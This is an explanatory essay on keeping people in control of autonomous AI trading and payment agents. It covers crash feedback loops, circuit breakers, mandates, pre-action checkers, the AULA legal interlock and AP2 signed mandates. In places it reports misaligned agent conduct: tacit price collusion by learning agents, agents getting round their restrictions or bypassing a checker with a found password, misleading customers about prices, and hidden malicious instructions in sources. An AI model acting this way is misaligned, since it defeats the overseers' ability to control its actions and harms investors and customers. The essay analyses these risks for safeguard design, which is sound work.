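Each fund has sold $350 million. A hard limit of $400 million at every firm would not have blocked any orders, and no risk manager would have seen a fault in her own firm's agent.

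The number that matters is the further fall that the agents' selling causes for each 1% the price drops. Call it k. With n agents in this example, k = 0.1 × n. If k is below 1, the selling dies out and

> total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

Five agents turn the 1% fall into a 2% fall, and nine turn it into a 10% fall. With ten or more, the selling does not stop on its own. The tenth firm may have tested its agent as carefully as the other nine firms tested theirs, but none of the ten can calculate k without knowing what the others' agents will do.

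The example leaves out new buyers, who usually appear when a price falls below what they think the shares are worth. A trading halt gives them the time they need to notice the fall and check that there is no good reason for it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% in minutes and recovered almost as fast. That September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The programs involved were ordinary trading algorithms, not AI agents.

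At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or on how quickly it completed the order.

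High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Like the imaginary selling agent, it treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of willing buyers. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

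At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to read an alert, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting other programs send buy orders.

The pause did not cover the shares themselves. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving strangely, and staff then had to decide whether to return. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but together they left the market without enough buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

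Researchers still disagree about the cause of the 2010 flash crash. The CME objected that the fund company's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that better-informed traders had been driving out market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, for hours beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this because the measure it relied on peaked only after the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen blamed a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He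 pleaded guilty in 2016, but few researchers regard him as the main cause.

Several of these explanations could be true together. The safeguard responded to the price, so nobody had to decide at 2:45:28 which ones were correct. The pause probably helped, given the timing of the recovery, but a single episode cannot prove that the market would have kept falling without it.

### How circuit breakers work

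A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits trading when a preset threshold is crossed. After 2010, US regulators introduced a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down for individual shares. It allows trades only within a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band extends 5% either way for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. If the best buying or selling price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which every other US trading venue must observe.

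Another scheme stops the whole US share market. Regulators created it after the crash of October 1987, and its present thresholds date from 2013. They measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close:

| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 2 | 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
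| 3 | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

In the example of the twenty funds, Level 1 would halt trading after the second round, before the agents sold the $4 billion of the third. But if nobody changed the agents' instructions and no buyers arrived, they would sell the $4 billion when trading resumed fifteen minutes later. Each firm would have to check its agent during the halt, and ideally a named person would have to approve the agent's restart. RTS 6 already requires such approval when a firm's own execution throttle switches a strategy off, but US exchanges do not require it after a market-wide halt.

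The people who set a circuit breaker's 7% threshold therefore decide in advance to refuse a class of trades, so nobody has to detect the problem or decide what to do while prices are falling. Deciding in advance also protects the decision from anyone who would lose money if trading stopped.

### Do halts calm a market or speed up a fall?

Before 2020, the US market-wide halt had been triggered only once, in October 1997. In March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, Level 1 halts stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The market fell further after some of these halts and closed 12% down on 16 March, but it never fell far enough to trigger Level 2. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and the Federal Reserve was also intervening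 heavily that month, so it is hard to tell how much the halts calmed trading.

China's experience was much worse. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

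The usual explanation is the magnet effect. An investor who fears being unable to sell during a halt sells before the price reaches the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it and gives others a reason to sell too. China's thresholds probably made this worse because they were only two percentage points apart. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt could see that the market might close within minutes. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

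In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a halt can raise volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it, even if all investors are rational. Studies of real trading have mixed results. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders in New York sped up their trading as the halt of October 1997 approached. Abad and Pascual did not find this behaviour on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that hits its price limit goes into a short auction. Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses in single shares on Nasdaq after 2010 interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

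Much seems to depend on how long traders expect to be locked out, because losing the rest of the day may cost them far more than a short auction.

None of this research covers AI agents, but an agent could easily produce a magnet effect by taking its instructions literally. The fund manager's agent has orders to sell everything by the close. If it still had 60,000 shares when the S&P 500 was down 18%, it could work out from the public thresholds that a further fall of two percentage points would make the task impossible, and sell at once. The manager could prevent this by telling it in advance that the deadline lapses if a halt is near.

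### Slowing the market itself

Circuit breakers leave trading at full speed until the threshold. Other proposals slow it down all the time.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange imposes on orders. The US exchange IEX delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds (0.00035 seconds) by sending it through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. In that time, the exchange can update the prices of slower investors' orders that are meant to follow the market, before faster traders take advantage of outdated prices. This makes trading fairer, but the delay is too short for human oversight, since a person who needs 30 seconds to decide would need a delay about 86,000 times longer.

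Speed bumps can also harm other traders. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one that delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds. It let some firms that supplied quotes avoid the delay, so they could withdraw a quote when they saw a large buyer coming. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley and colleagues, found that these firms profited while trading conditions across the Canadian market got worse.

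Frequent batch auctions would change the market more. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed them in 2015, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. An exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price, so arriving a microsecond before someone else would give no advantage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later examined nine weeks of trading in large UK shares. They found that traders raced to be first to an outdated price about once a minute in each share, and that these races accounted for roughly a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

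Auctions are less certain to help people keep control. In a continuous market, the first agent's sale moves the price and sets off the next agent within milliseconds. An auction matches all the sales from an interval against all the waiting buyers at once, which may soften the first fall in price. But if the twenty agents react again after every auction, and auctions run every tenth of a second, three rounds take less than half a second. Even at the five-second interval that the Taiwan Stock Exchange used until March 2020, three rounds would take fifteen seconds, which would leave a person little time to intervene.

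Longer intervals between auctions would help people but make investors wait. A dealer who has just sold shares to a client and wants to replace them would risk a price change until the next auction, and would charge for that risk. If one exchange used auctions while its rivals traded continuously, traders in a hurry would move to those rivals. It therefore seems more sensible to use long auctions only after a circuit breaker has stopped trading, as several European exchanges do.

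### Experiments with artificial traders

Agents that trade on their own are still rare, so researchers study them in simulations. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, set up a game in which AI investors own shares in a fund and must each decide whether to redeem them (ask for their money back). If enough of them redeem, the fund fails and those who stayed may get nothing. A fund with very weak investments fails whatever the investors do, and one with very strong investments survives even if they all redeem. In between, it is reasonable for each investor to do what the others do.

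The researchers compared large language models with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how much each action pays and adjusts it after each result. In its simplest form, the rule is

> new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough that nobody had a reason to leave. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose staying pays 8 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6, while redeeming always pays 4. An investor program with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with the correct estimate of 6 for staying. After one failure, the estimate drops to 3, which is less than 4, so the program redeems. Unless it tries staying again, its estimate remains too low and it keeps redeeming. Each investor learns separately, but they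 all end up redeeming.

The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, they were unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. Anand and colleagues see this as a possible remedy for the unpredictability. In a falling market, though, agreement could be harmful, because disagreement leaves some investors willing to buy. The evidence about beliefs is also indirect, because the researchers used a language model to extract them from the agents' written reasoning.

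Learning programs can also coordinate to their own advantage. In a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both returned to high prices. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found that agents built on large language models could reach high prices much sooner, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high prices rose.

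Two other studies examined the same question in financial markets. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found that Q-learning market makers charged investors more than the competitive price, though the markup was smaller when more of them competed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated traders with private information learned to trade cautiously instead of competing away their profits. In some runs, the threat of retaliation deterred them from competing harder, as in the pricing study. In others, they stayed cautious because they all learned too little from their bad results. In both cases, prices reflected less of what the traders knew.

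A circuit breaker would not stop this kind of collusion, because prices may stay stable throughout. Detecting it would require surveillance that compares the agents' prices with those that competition would produce.

Project Logos, a collaboration between the BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, studies a case closer to that of the twenty funds. According to BIS, it will let large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS's poster for the project says it also plans to examine how agents amplify shocks under stress and which interventions could change their behaviour. The work was still under way in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*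 (2026).

A simulation can show that a run is possible and why it happens. In the redemption game, a run can start among programs that nobody designed to cause one. Researchers can also rerun the same shock with one change, such as a different model or an earlier halt, which is impossible with a real crash. But they cannot tell from the game how often such a run would happen in a real market or how far prices would fall. The game's agents had only one decision to make and no risk managers, and a real market includes people and older programs that might buy when the agents sell. A simulated market would be a more convincing basis for choosing thresholds if it first reproduced known episodes, such as the crash of May 2010.

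### A halt for faulty AI models

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a crash. She raised this as a question to explore in simulations, along with whether agents could take public policy goals into account. She did not propose a threshold or say who would order the halt.

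The Bank had become more worried over the previous months. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, the Bank was testing for herding and rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

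In September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A kill switch might not halt trading, since it could also shut down a model and leave the market open. In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups.

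According to Business Quarter, the FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give agents. In the autumn survey of UK firms, 46% of those that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, though that figure covers all kinds of work. There is probably still time to design a trading halt before markets need one, but the design problems are serious.

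**Recognising the cause.** A price fall looks the same whether AI agents, older programs or frightened people are selling. The official account of the May 2010 flash crash took almost five months, and researchers still dispute it. In the EU, firms' order records identify the algorithm behind an order but not any AI model it relies on, and an ordinary algorithm may be acting on an AI forecast. Even if regulators required the records to name the model, they would not show whether twenty agents selling at once were making the same mistake or reacting correctly to bad news. A halt triggered by price avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the cause first.

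Stopping only the AI agents could make a crash worse, because some of them would be buyers. In 2010, prices swung wildly partly because so many automated traders had withdrawn. Halting only the agents that use a faulty model would make more sense if the model's supplier could quickly confirm the fault and tell firms which agents to stop.

Reporting could help spot a faulty model before it causes a crash. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. If three firms reported the same odd response to a headline, the regulator could warn the others. Hall has also said heads of trading will be responsible if AI strategies go wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. That gives each of them a reason to check their own agent, but it would be hard to blame any one of the twenty for a fall that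 took at least ten to cause.

When futures trading paused in 2010, shares kept trading, and agents can move to an open market faster than people can. US rules address much of this problem by halting all share venues together and coordinating the halt with futures and options markets. UK and EU exchanges mainly pause individual shares, at thresholds each exchange sets itself. A market-wide halt there would need a common trigger and someone with authority over every venue. It would still not cover foreign markets or cryptocurrency exchanges, so agents might sell whatever still traded there.

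Halting shares one at a time is no substitute for halting the whole market. On 24 August 2015, the US scheme for halting single shares triggered 1,278 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not value a fund properly while some of the shares in it were halted, so they were less willing to buy it.

A trading halt can trap people who have to sell. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may have to send her broker cash by the afternoon, and a fund may owe money to clients who are leaving. If they cannot sell shares, they may have to sell bonds instead, which spreads the fall in prices to the bond market. Exempting them from the halt would create a loophole, because almost any seller could claim an urgent need. Brokers and clearing houses could extend their payment deadlines by the length of the halt, but they would carry the risk that the customer could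 not pay when trading resumed. That risk is easy to bear for fifteen minutes, but a halt that lasted until someone found the fault in an AI model could go on for days. Knight's engineers could not find a fault in their own router in 45 minutes.

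## How can a person refuse before the agent acts?

A trading halt begins only after prices have moved. A firm can act earlier on its own agents by deciding in advance what they may not do and having software apply that decision to every action. The person deciding can take her time because she doesn't have to react when the agent acts. Pre-trade controls already work this way for orders to an exchange. The same method can cover other actions, such as sending files or changing a server's settings.

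### How the check works

The firm starts by writing a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority to the agent with a purpose, limits and an expiry date. Each action then goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as selling 500 shares on a named exchange at $50 or more.
2. A separate component, the checker, confirms which agent is asking, whom it acts for, and that it is still the version someone approved.
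3. The checker compares the action with the mandate's purpose, limits and expiry date.
4. The checker allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a named person and holds it until she answers.
5. The checker, or another system outside the agent's reach, records the request, the rule, the result and the time.

All of this works only if the agent has no other way to act. If it finds a password to the brokerage account in an old file, it can send orders that bypass the checker.

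Security software often restricts what an agent can reach, but this does not control what the agent does there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that places an order above its spending limit with a supplier whose address the firm has approved. An address filter would allow the order, but the checker, which also looks at the amount, would stop it.

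When the checker escalates an action, the person should approve only that exact action. If the fund manager approves a sale at $50, but the price dropped to $47 while she was reading the request, the agent has to ask again.

### A register of standing instructions

The checker needs a current mandate for every agent, and many firms may not have a list of their agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved agents at work. Only one in five had a set way to shut down agents they no longer needed. The survey was done for a vendor of control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call it rough.

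An agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent to restart a server every night because a fault slowly fills the server's memory. Six months later, colleagues have fixed the fault and the engineer has changed jobs, but the agent still restarts it every night and interrupts other people's work.

Their remedy is a register with four entries for each agent. For the fund manager's sale, it might look like this:

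| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The fund manager |
| One-line purpose, written by the owner | Sell 100,000 shares by Friday's close to pay investors who are leaving |
| Least permissions | Read prices and sell shares in this one company, but not buy any |
| Expiry date | Friday, at the close of trading |

A later reader can tell from the purpose when the instruction no longer makes sense. If the investors decide to stay, for example, anyone who reads the entry can see that the sale should stop. The agent stops on the expiry date unless someone renews it, so a forgotten agent does not keep running. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the register to a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited authority, which the giver can revoke.

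Renewal can become a habit, though. A manager with 300 agents to renew on 31 December will probably approve them without review. Spreading out the renewal dates and making owners rewrite each agent's purpose every time would help a little. A mandate that expires in the middle of a task can also do damage, for example when an agent has moved half of a database to a new server. The mandate should therefore state whether the agent finishes the step or undoes it.

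A person can use a register to refuse an agent only if the checker reads the register and blocks any agent without a current entry.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would give such entries legal force between companies. A deployer would register each agent with an independent registry, which would tie the agent to a person or company accountable for it. The public record would show that someone is responsible for the agent and whether its authority is still valid, but not names or contract terms.

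The deployer also signs a mandate, roughly like an employment contract, that sets out what the agent may do, whom to consult and how to retire the agent. If two companies' agents deal with each other, the companies sign a contract that sets out what the agents may ask for and who bears a loss.

These documents are machine-readable. A clause in ordinary legal language can be paired with a rule that a computer can apply, and the rule doesn't need to capture the clause's full meaning. In one example, a duty to act "as a good agent" is paired with a rule that the agent must call its owner five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy.

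A component called the legal interlock checks each action that has legal consequences before the agent takes it. The interlock can allow, deny or escalate the action, or forward the question to a central system if it lacks the information it needs. It denies an action that falls outside the contract with the other company. If the action is within that contract but outside the agent's mandate, or if this is unclear, the interlock escalates it to a person. The other company's interlock also checks the action, so a payment has to pass two checks run by organisations with different interests.

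If the deployer revokes an agent's authority, its interlock refuses any further actions, and the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents become invalid. Other companies' interlocks refuse those credentials once they receive notice of the revocation, but before then they may accept any that have not expired. If credentials last ten minutes, a revoked agent could keep dealing with an uninformed company for at most ten minutes. Under common law, those deals may still bind the deployer if the other side acted in good faith and did not know about the revocation.

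The proposal also covers cases where the person cannot be reached. In the cinema example, the agent buys no tickets if nobody answers its call. Blycha and colleagues also describe a fictional rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains. An onboard chip keeps applying the rules of the drone's mission plan, and the drone has no authority to act beyond the plan's limits.

If nobody answers an agent's request for approval, doing nothing is a safe default for cinema tickets, but not always for a trade or a network. The fund manager's agent might stop selling with 60,000 shares left in a falling market. A security agent that waits for an answer while an intruder copies files gives the intruder time to copy more. The owner should choose a default for each kind of escalation, preferably one she can undo later. For example, the security agent could disconnect the affected machine and leave its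 files alone.

AULA has not yet been tested as a whole. Blycha and colleagues call their statements that it prevents particular failures "design claims", which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They leave measurements, including how much time the check adds to each action, to a later paper on a simulation. This delay matters a great deal in a fast domain, because traders will look for ways around a slow checker. They also concede that an interlock could forge or suppress its own records, that bad drafting could do more harm than good, and that an operator could keep an agent outside the system and deal with parties that do not check.

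The closest evidence comes from systems that answer questions but don't act. Blycha and colleagues describe a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put a fixed layer of rules around ten AI models that answered questions for a government. The layer reduced the largest difference between the models' refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, so refusals depended much less on which model was used. But one version of the layer presented every source in its registry as authoritative, which made the system more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources. The researchers fixed the affected cases with an extra check. A follow-up study excluded agents from its recommendations.

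### Exact rules and rules that need interpretation

A computer can apply some rules exactly. It can tell whether an order is above $50,000, whether the counterparty is on an approved list, and whether the agent has sent more than ten messages in a minute. The same input always gives the same answer, so an investigator can rerun the check later.

An exact rule can still fail if its data are wrong. At Citigroup, a missing price turned a $444 billion basket into a displayed total of −58,000,000. A rule that blocks totals above $100 million would have let the basket through. The checker should therefore also block any action for which it lacks current data.

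Other rules need interpretation, such as a rule that every trade must be "in the client's interest" or that a message must not mislead. Under AULA, the parties name an evaluator for these rules in advance. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model or a combination. A learned component may block or escalate more actions, but it cannot permit an action that has been denied. This limits the harm from a bad judgement, but the component may still fail to block or escalate a harmful action that the exact rules allow.

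Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, 50 of them against the client's interest, and an AI checker blocks 90% of the bad actions and 2% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but the 90% is similar to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked.

> bad actions missed: 50 × 10% = 5
>
> good actions blocked: 9,950 × 2% = 199

The checker blocks 244 actions, and more than four out of five of them are harmless. The firm could change the arrangement in several ways:

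| Arrangement | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One AI checker | 5 | 199 |
| A more lenient checker that catches 60% and wrongly blocks 0.2% | 20 | about 20 |
| Two independent checkers, either of which can block | 0.5 | about 394 |
| One checker, with a person reviewing what it blocks | about 16 | about 28 |
| Exact rules that clear 9,000 harmless actions before the AI checker sees the rest | 5 | 19 |

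The reviewer in the fourth row is as accurate as the participants who used the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study. They approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones. At their pace of 33 seconds a request, she would need a little over two hours a day. She approves most of the good actions that the checker flagged, but also about 11 of the bad ones. A real reviewer might do worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while fewer than one in five of hers would be.

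Two checkers with independent errors miss only one bad action every two days, but if they run on the same model, they may both miss the same five every day. Blycha and colleagues therefore want safeguards spread across different mechanisms, models and organisations. They also cite research in which language models recognised their own output and scored it higher than other models' output, so a checker should preferably run on a different model from the agent it checks.

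Adding exact rules looks like the best option in the table, on the assumption that those rules never approve a bad action. The firm can write some exact rules to protect the client's interest, such as a minimum price and a ban on trading with its own affiliates, but an agent could obey them all and still sell at a bad time. Legislators have a similar problem when they turn laws into code. Most of that work is still in pilots and focuses on rules such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits.

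### Is a decision made in advance still human control?

An investor who orders her broker to sell if the price reaches $50 is clearly responsible for the sale, even if she is asleep when it happens. Blycha and colleagues use a similar example to argue that judgement written in advance is still the judgement of the person who wrote it. Giving instructions in advance also fits the definition of control used so far, which includes preventing an action as well as stopping it. But the investor knows exactly what will happen at $50, while the fund manager who approves a mandate knows much less about what her agent will do.

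In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive for military systems that act faster than a commander can follow or while out of contact with her. In the directive, the commander authorises beforehand what the system may do. Devitt based it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide.

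Devitt considers a commander responsible only if the commander decides freely, is capable of the job, and knows enough about the system and the situation. Someone who signs on the basis of partial information, or just ticks a box, does not meet these conditions.

The commander therefore rehearses in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down a fast operation until she can follow each decision, and speed up a slow one so she does not lose concentration. The fund manager could do the same by replaying the crash of May 2010 and watching her agent trade one order at a time. She might discover that it sells faster when volume rises, which she could not learn from its mandate.

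The three proposals differ mainly in how the person prepares and what enforces her decision:

| | Register of standing instructions | AULA | Advance control directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person writes | A one-line purpose, permissions and an expiry date | Legal terms, some paired with exact rules | Permitted missions, limits, goals, risk preferences and lines of responsibility |
| How she prepares | Writes the purpose herself | Drafts or approves the terms, with legal advice if needed | Rehearses with experts in simulation |
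| What enforces it | Permissions and expiry | A separate check before each action | The system follows the directive |
| Evidence that it works | None yet | None yet for the whole system | None yet |

Some AI agents have already got round their restrictions, so Devitt's assumption that a machine cannot deviate from the actions its commander has authorised is too optimistic for AI agents, though it may hold for a simple machine. A firm would do better to combine Devitt's rehearsal with a separate checker. It could start with the register, the cheapest of the three.

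Devitt's medical model also gives reason for caution. Advance care directives have existed since the 1970s and have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. But Devitt cites much evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. She replies that people can limit a machine to functions they can plan for. This works for an agent selling one company's shares by Friday, but much less well for one managing a whole fund.

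A person who decides in advance controls the cases she considered and anything the checker blocks by default. In other cases, she relies on the agent to behave well, so she still needs a way to intervene while it runs.

### What can get past the rules?

Some harmful actions break no rule because the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate them. Blycha and colleagues discuss an example from the legal scholar Kolt, in which an agent runs a profitable online business through dubious practices. Such an agent could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved counterparties.

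The usual safeguard is to block or escalate anything the mandate does not expressly allow. This would stop the agent from opening a new line of business but not from setting the misleading prices, because pricing is part of its job. To catch those prices, the firm needs an interpretive check or someone who regularly reads a sample of what the agent tells customers.

Other rules fail because their limits are too wide. If an agent has never needed to sell more than 120,000 shares in a day, a limit of 5 million will stop only very large errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI laboratories, warn that the power to stop can exist on paper while the conditions that trigger it are never met. They add that rules move discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger.

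A firm can test a limit by replaying past mistakes and counting how many the limit would have blocked. But a limit that is too tight escalates so many actions that the person reviewing them may soon approve them by reflex. Under AULA, a large number of escalations leads to a second approver or narrower authority for the agent. Blycha and colleagues concede that they cannot make anyone think carefully before approving.

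Small actions can also add up to something the firm would have refused. Suppose a customer service agent may read up to 100 customer records per request. After 1,000 requests, it could have read 100,000 records without breaking the rule. A cumulative limit of 500 records a day would prevent this, but the details matter:

- **Simultaneous requests.** The agent has read 450 records and makes two requests for 50 at the same moment. If the checker looks at the total before either request has gone through, it allows both, and the agent ends up with 550. The checker has to reserve the records before it allows the request.
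- **Sub-agents.** If the agent creates ten sub-agents with the same limit, they can read 5,000 records between them. AULA therefore provides for ceilings on the whole group as well as on each agent.
- **Long periods.** At 500 records a day, the agent could still read 100,000 in 200 days. If the mandate expires after 30 days, it can read at most 15,000 before someone has to renew it.

A cumulative limit does not help when the actions are of different kinds, because there is no total to limit. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent first copied raw invoice rows into a file and later asked to send that file to an auditor. The checker can record what the agent has read, so an exact rule could hold every outgoing file until a person has reviewed it, once the agent has opened the raw invoices. The rule would also delay some harmless files.

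For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only backup of a database, the firm can require two people to approve them, so that one careless approval is not enough. AULA has a technical version of this, in which several separately run interlocks each hold part of a credential. Each contributes its part only if its own check allows the action. The action cannot go ahead until enough parts are combined, so one compromised interlock cannot authorize it alone.

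Trades are hard to reverse, but two people cannot approve every order in a fast market. They can approve the agent's mandate and any later increase in its limits. If increases did not need both approvals, a trader could get an oversized order through by raising the limit first.

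## How do consent and reversal work when agents buy and pay?

A firm can employ someone to write its agent's mandate and test the limits. A shopper has to write her own, often in one sentence. Suppose she tells an agent, "Book my holiday for under £1,500." Breeden used "book my holiday" as an example in her June speech. The purchase might go like this:

1. The agent turns the sentence into conditions, such as a destination, dates and a maximum price.
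2. The shopper approves either those conditions or the finished booking.
3. The agent picks flights for £850 and a hotel for £600, then sends both orders with her payment details.
4. The airline and the hotel accept the orders, and her card issuer approves the payments within seconds.
5. If something is wrong, she asks the airline or the hotel for a refund. If they refuse, she can ask her card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant through the card network.

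A booking and its payment become final at different times. A non-refundable ticket is final as soon as the airline issues it, but a card issuer can often reverse the payment months later. The 14-day right to cancel many online purchases in the UK and the EU does not cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

The only record of a shopper's consent may be her chat with the agent. A bank may therefore see what the agent spent but not what she authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out.

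Meta's shopping agent Muse, which reached the UK on 24 November, asks for approval before it completes a purchase and pays with the customer's bank card, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). The card number itself doesn't limit how much the agent can spend. Days before Muse reached the UK, another agent bought nine small pizzas in the FCA's sandbox under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. The mandate capped each payment and the monthly total. The FCA says Meta declined to test Muse in the sandbox first.

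### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the merchant and the bank check the shopper's consent for themselves. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates the current version, 0.2, to April. AP2 does not move money, so it can work with cards, bank transfers or digital currencies.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to have two digitally signed documents. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make this booking, and a payment mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for it. If the shopper is present, she reviews the finished booking and signs both. If she will be absent, she signs "open" mandates containing her conditions beforehand, and the agent later signs "closed" ones for the booking it chooses. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program cannot use them, and they should expire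 as soon as the task allows.

Three parties can then refuse:

- **The credential provider**, such as her bank or digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before it releases any payment details.
- **The merchant** checks the checkout mandate before it completes the sale.
- **The merchant's payment processor** checks that the payment details belong to this sale before it takes the money.

Ordinary code must carry out these checks, and the screen where she signs must not rely on a language model either. The specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

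But the agent still drafts the conditions she signs. If it turned "under £1,500" into "£1,500 per person" and she didn't notice, every later check would use the wrong limit. A limit that covers several sellers can fail too. AP2 requires the agent to show each party only the conditions that party needs, so the airline and the hotel could each confirm that its own price was under £1,500 while the total came to £1,700. A credential provider that handled both payments could add them up. Otherwise, she would be safer with separate limits of £900 for the flights and £600 for the hotel.

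In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the shopper and every other party saw. The specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute.

### The card networks' schemes

Card networks distinguish payments that a customer makes on the spot from payments that a merchant takes later under an earlier agreement. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, says that an agent's purchase fits neither category well, because the customer is absent and may never have dealt with the merchant. Fraud checks are another obstacle, since a bank that detects no typing and an IP address in a data centre may send the customer's phone a passcode that the agent cannot read.

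Since April, Visa's rules have required agents' payments to meet its identity checks and use a token in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check whether the network has approved the agent, which customer it represents and which payment details it carries. According to FBT Gibbons, a payment outside the customer's limits fails before it reaches the bank for authorisation. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants.

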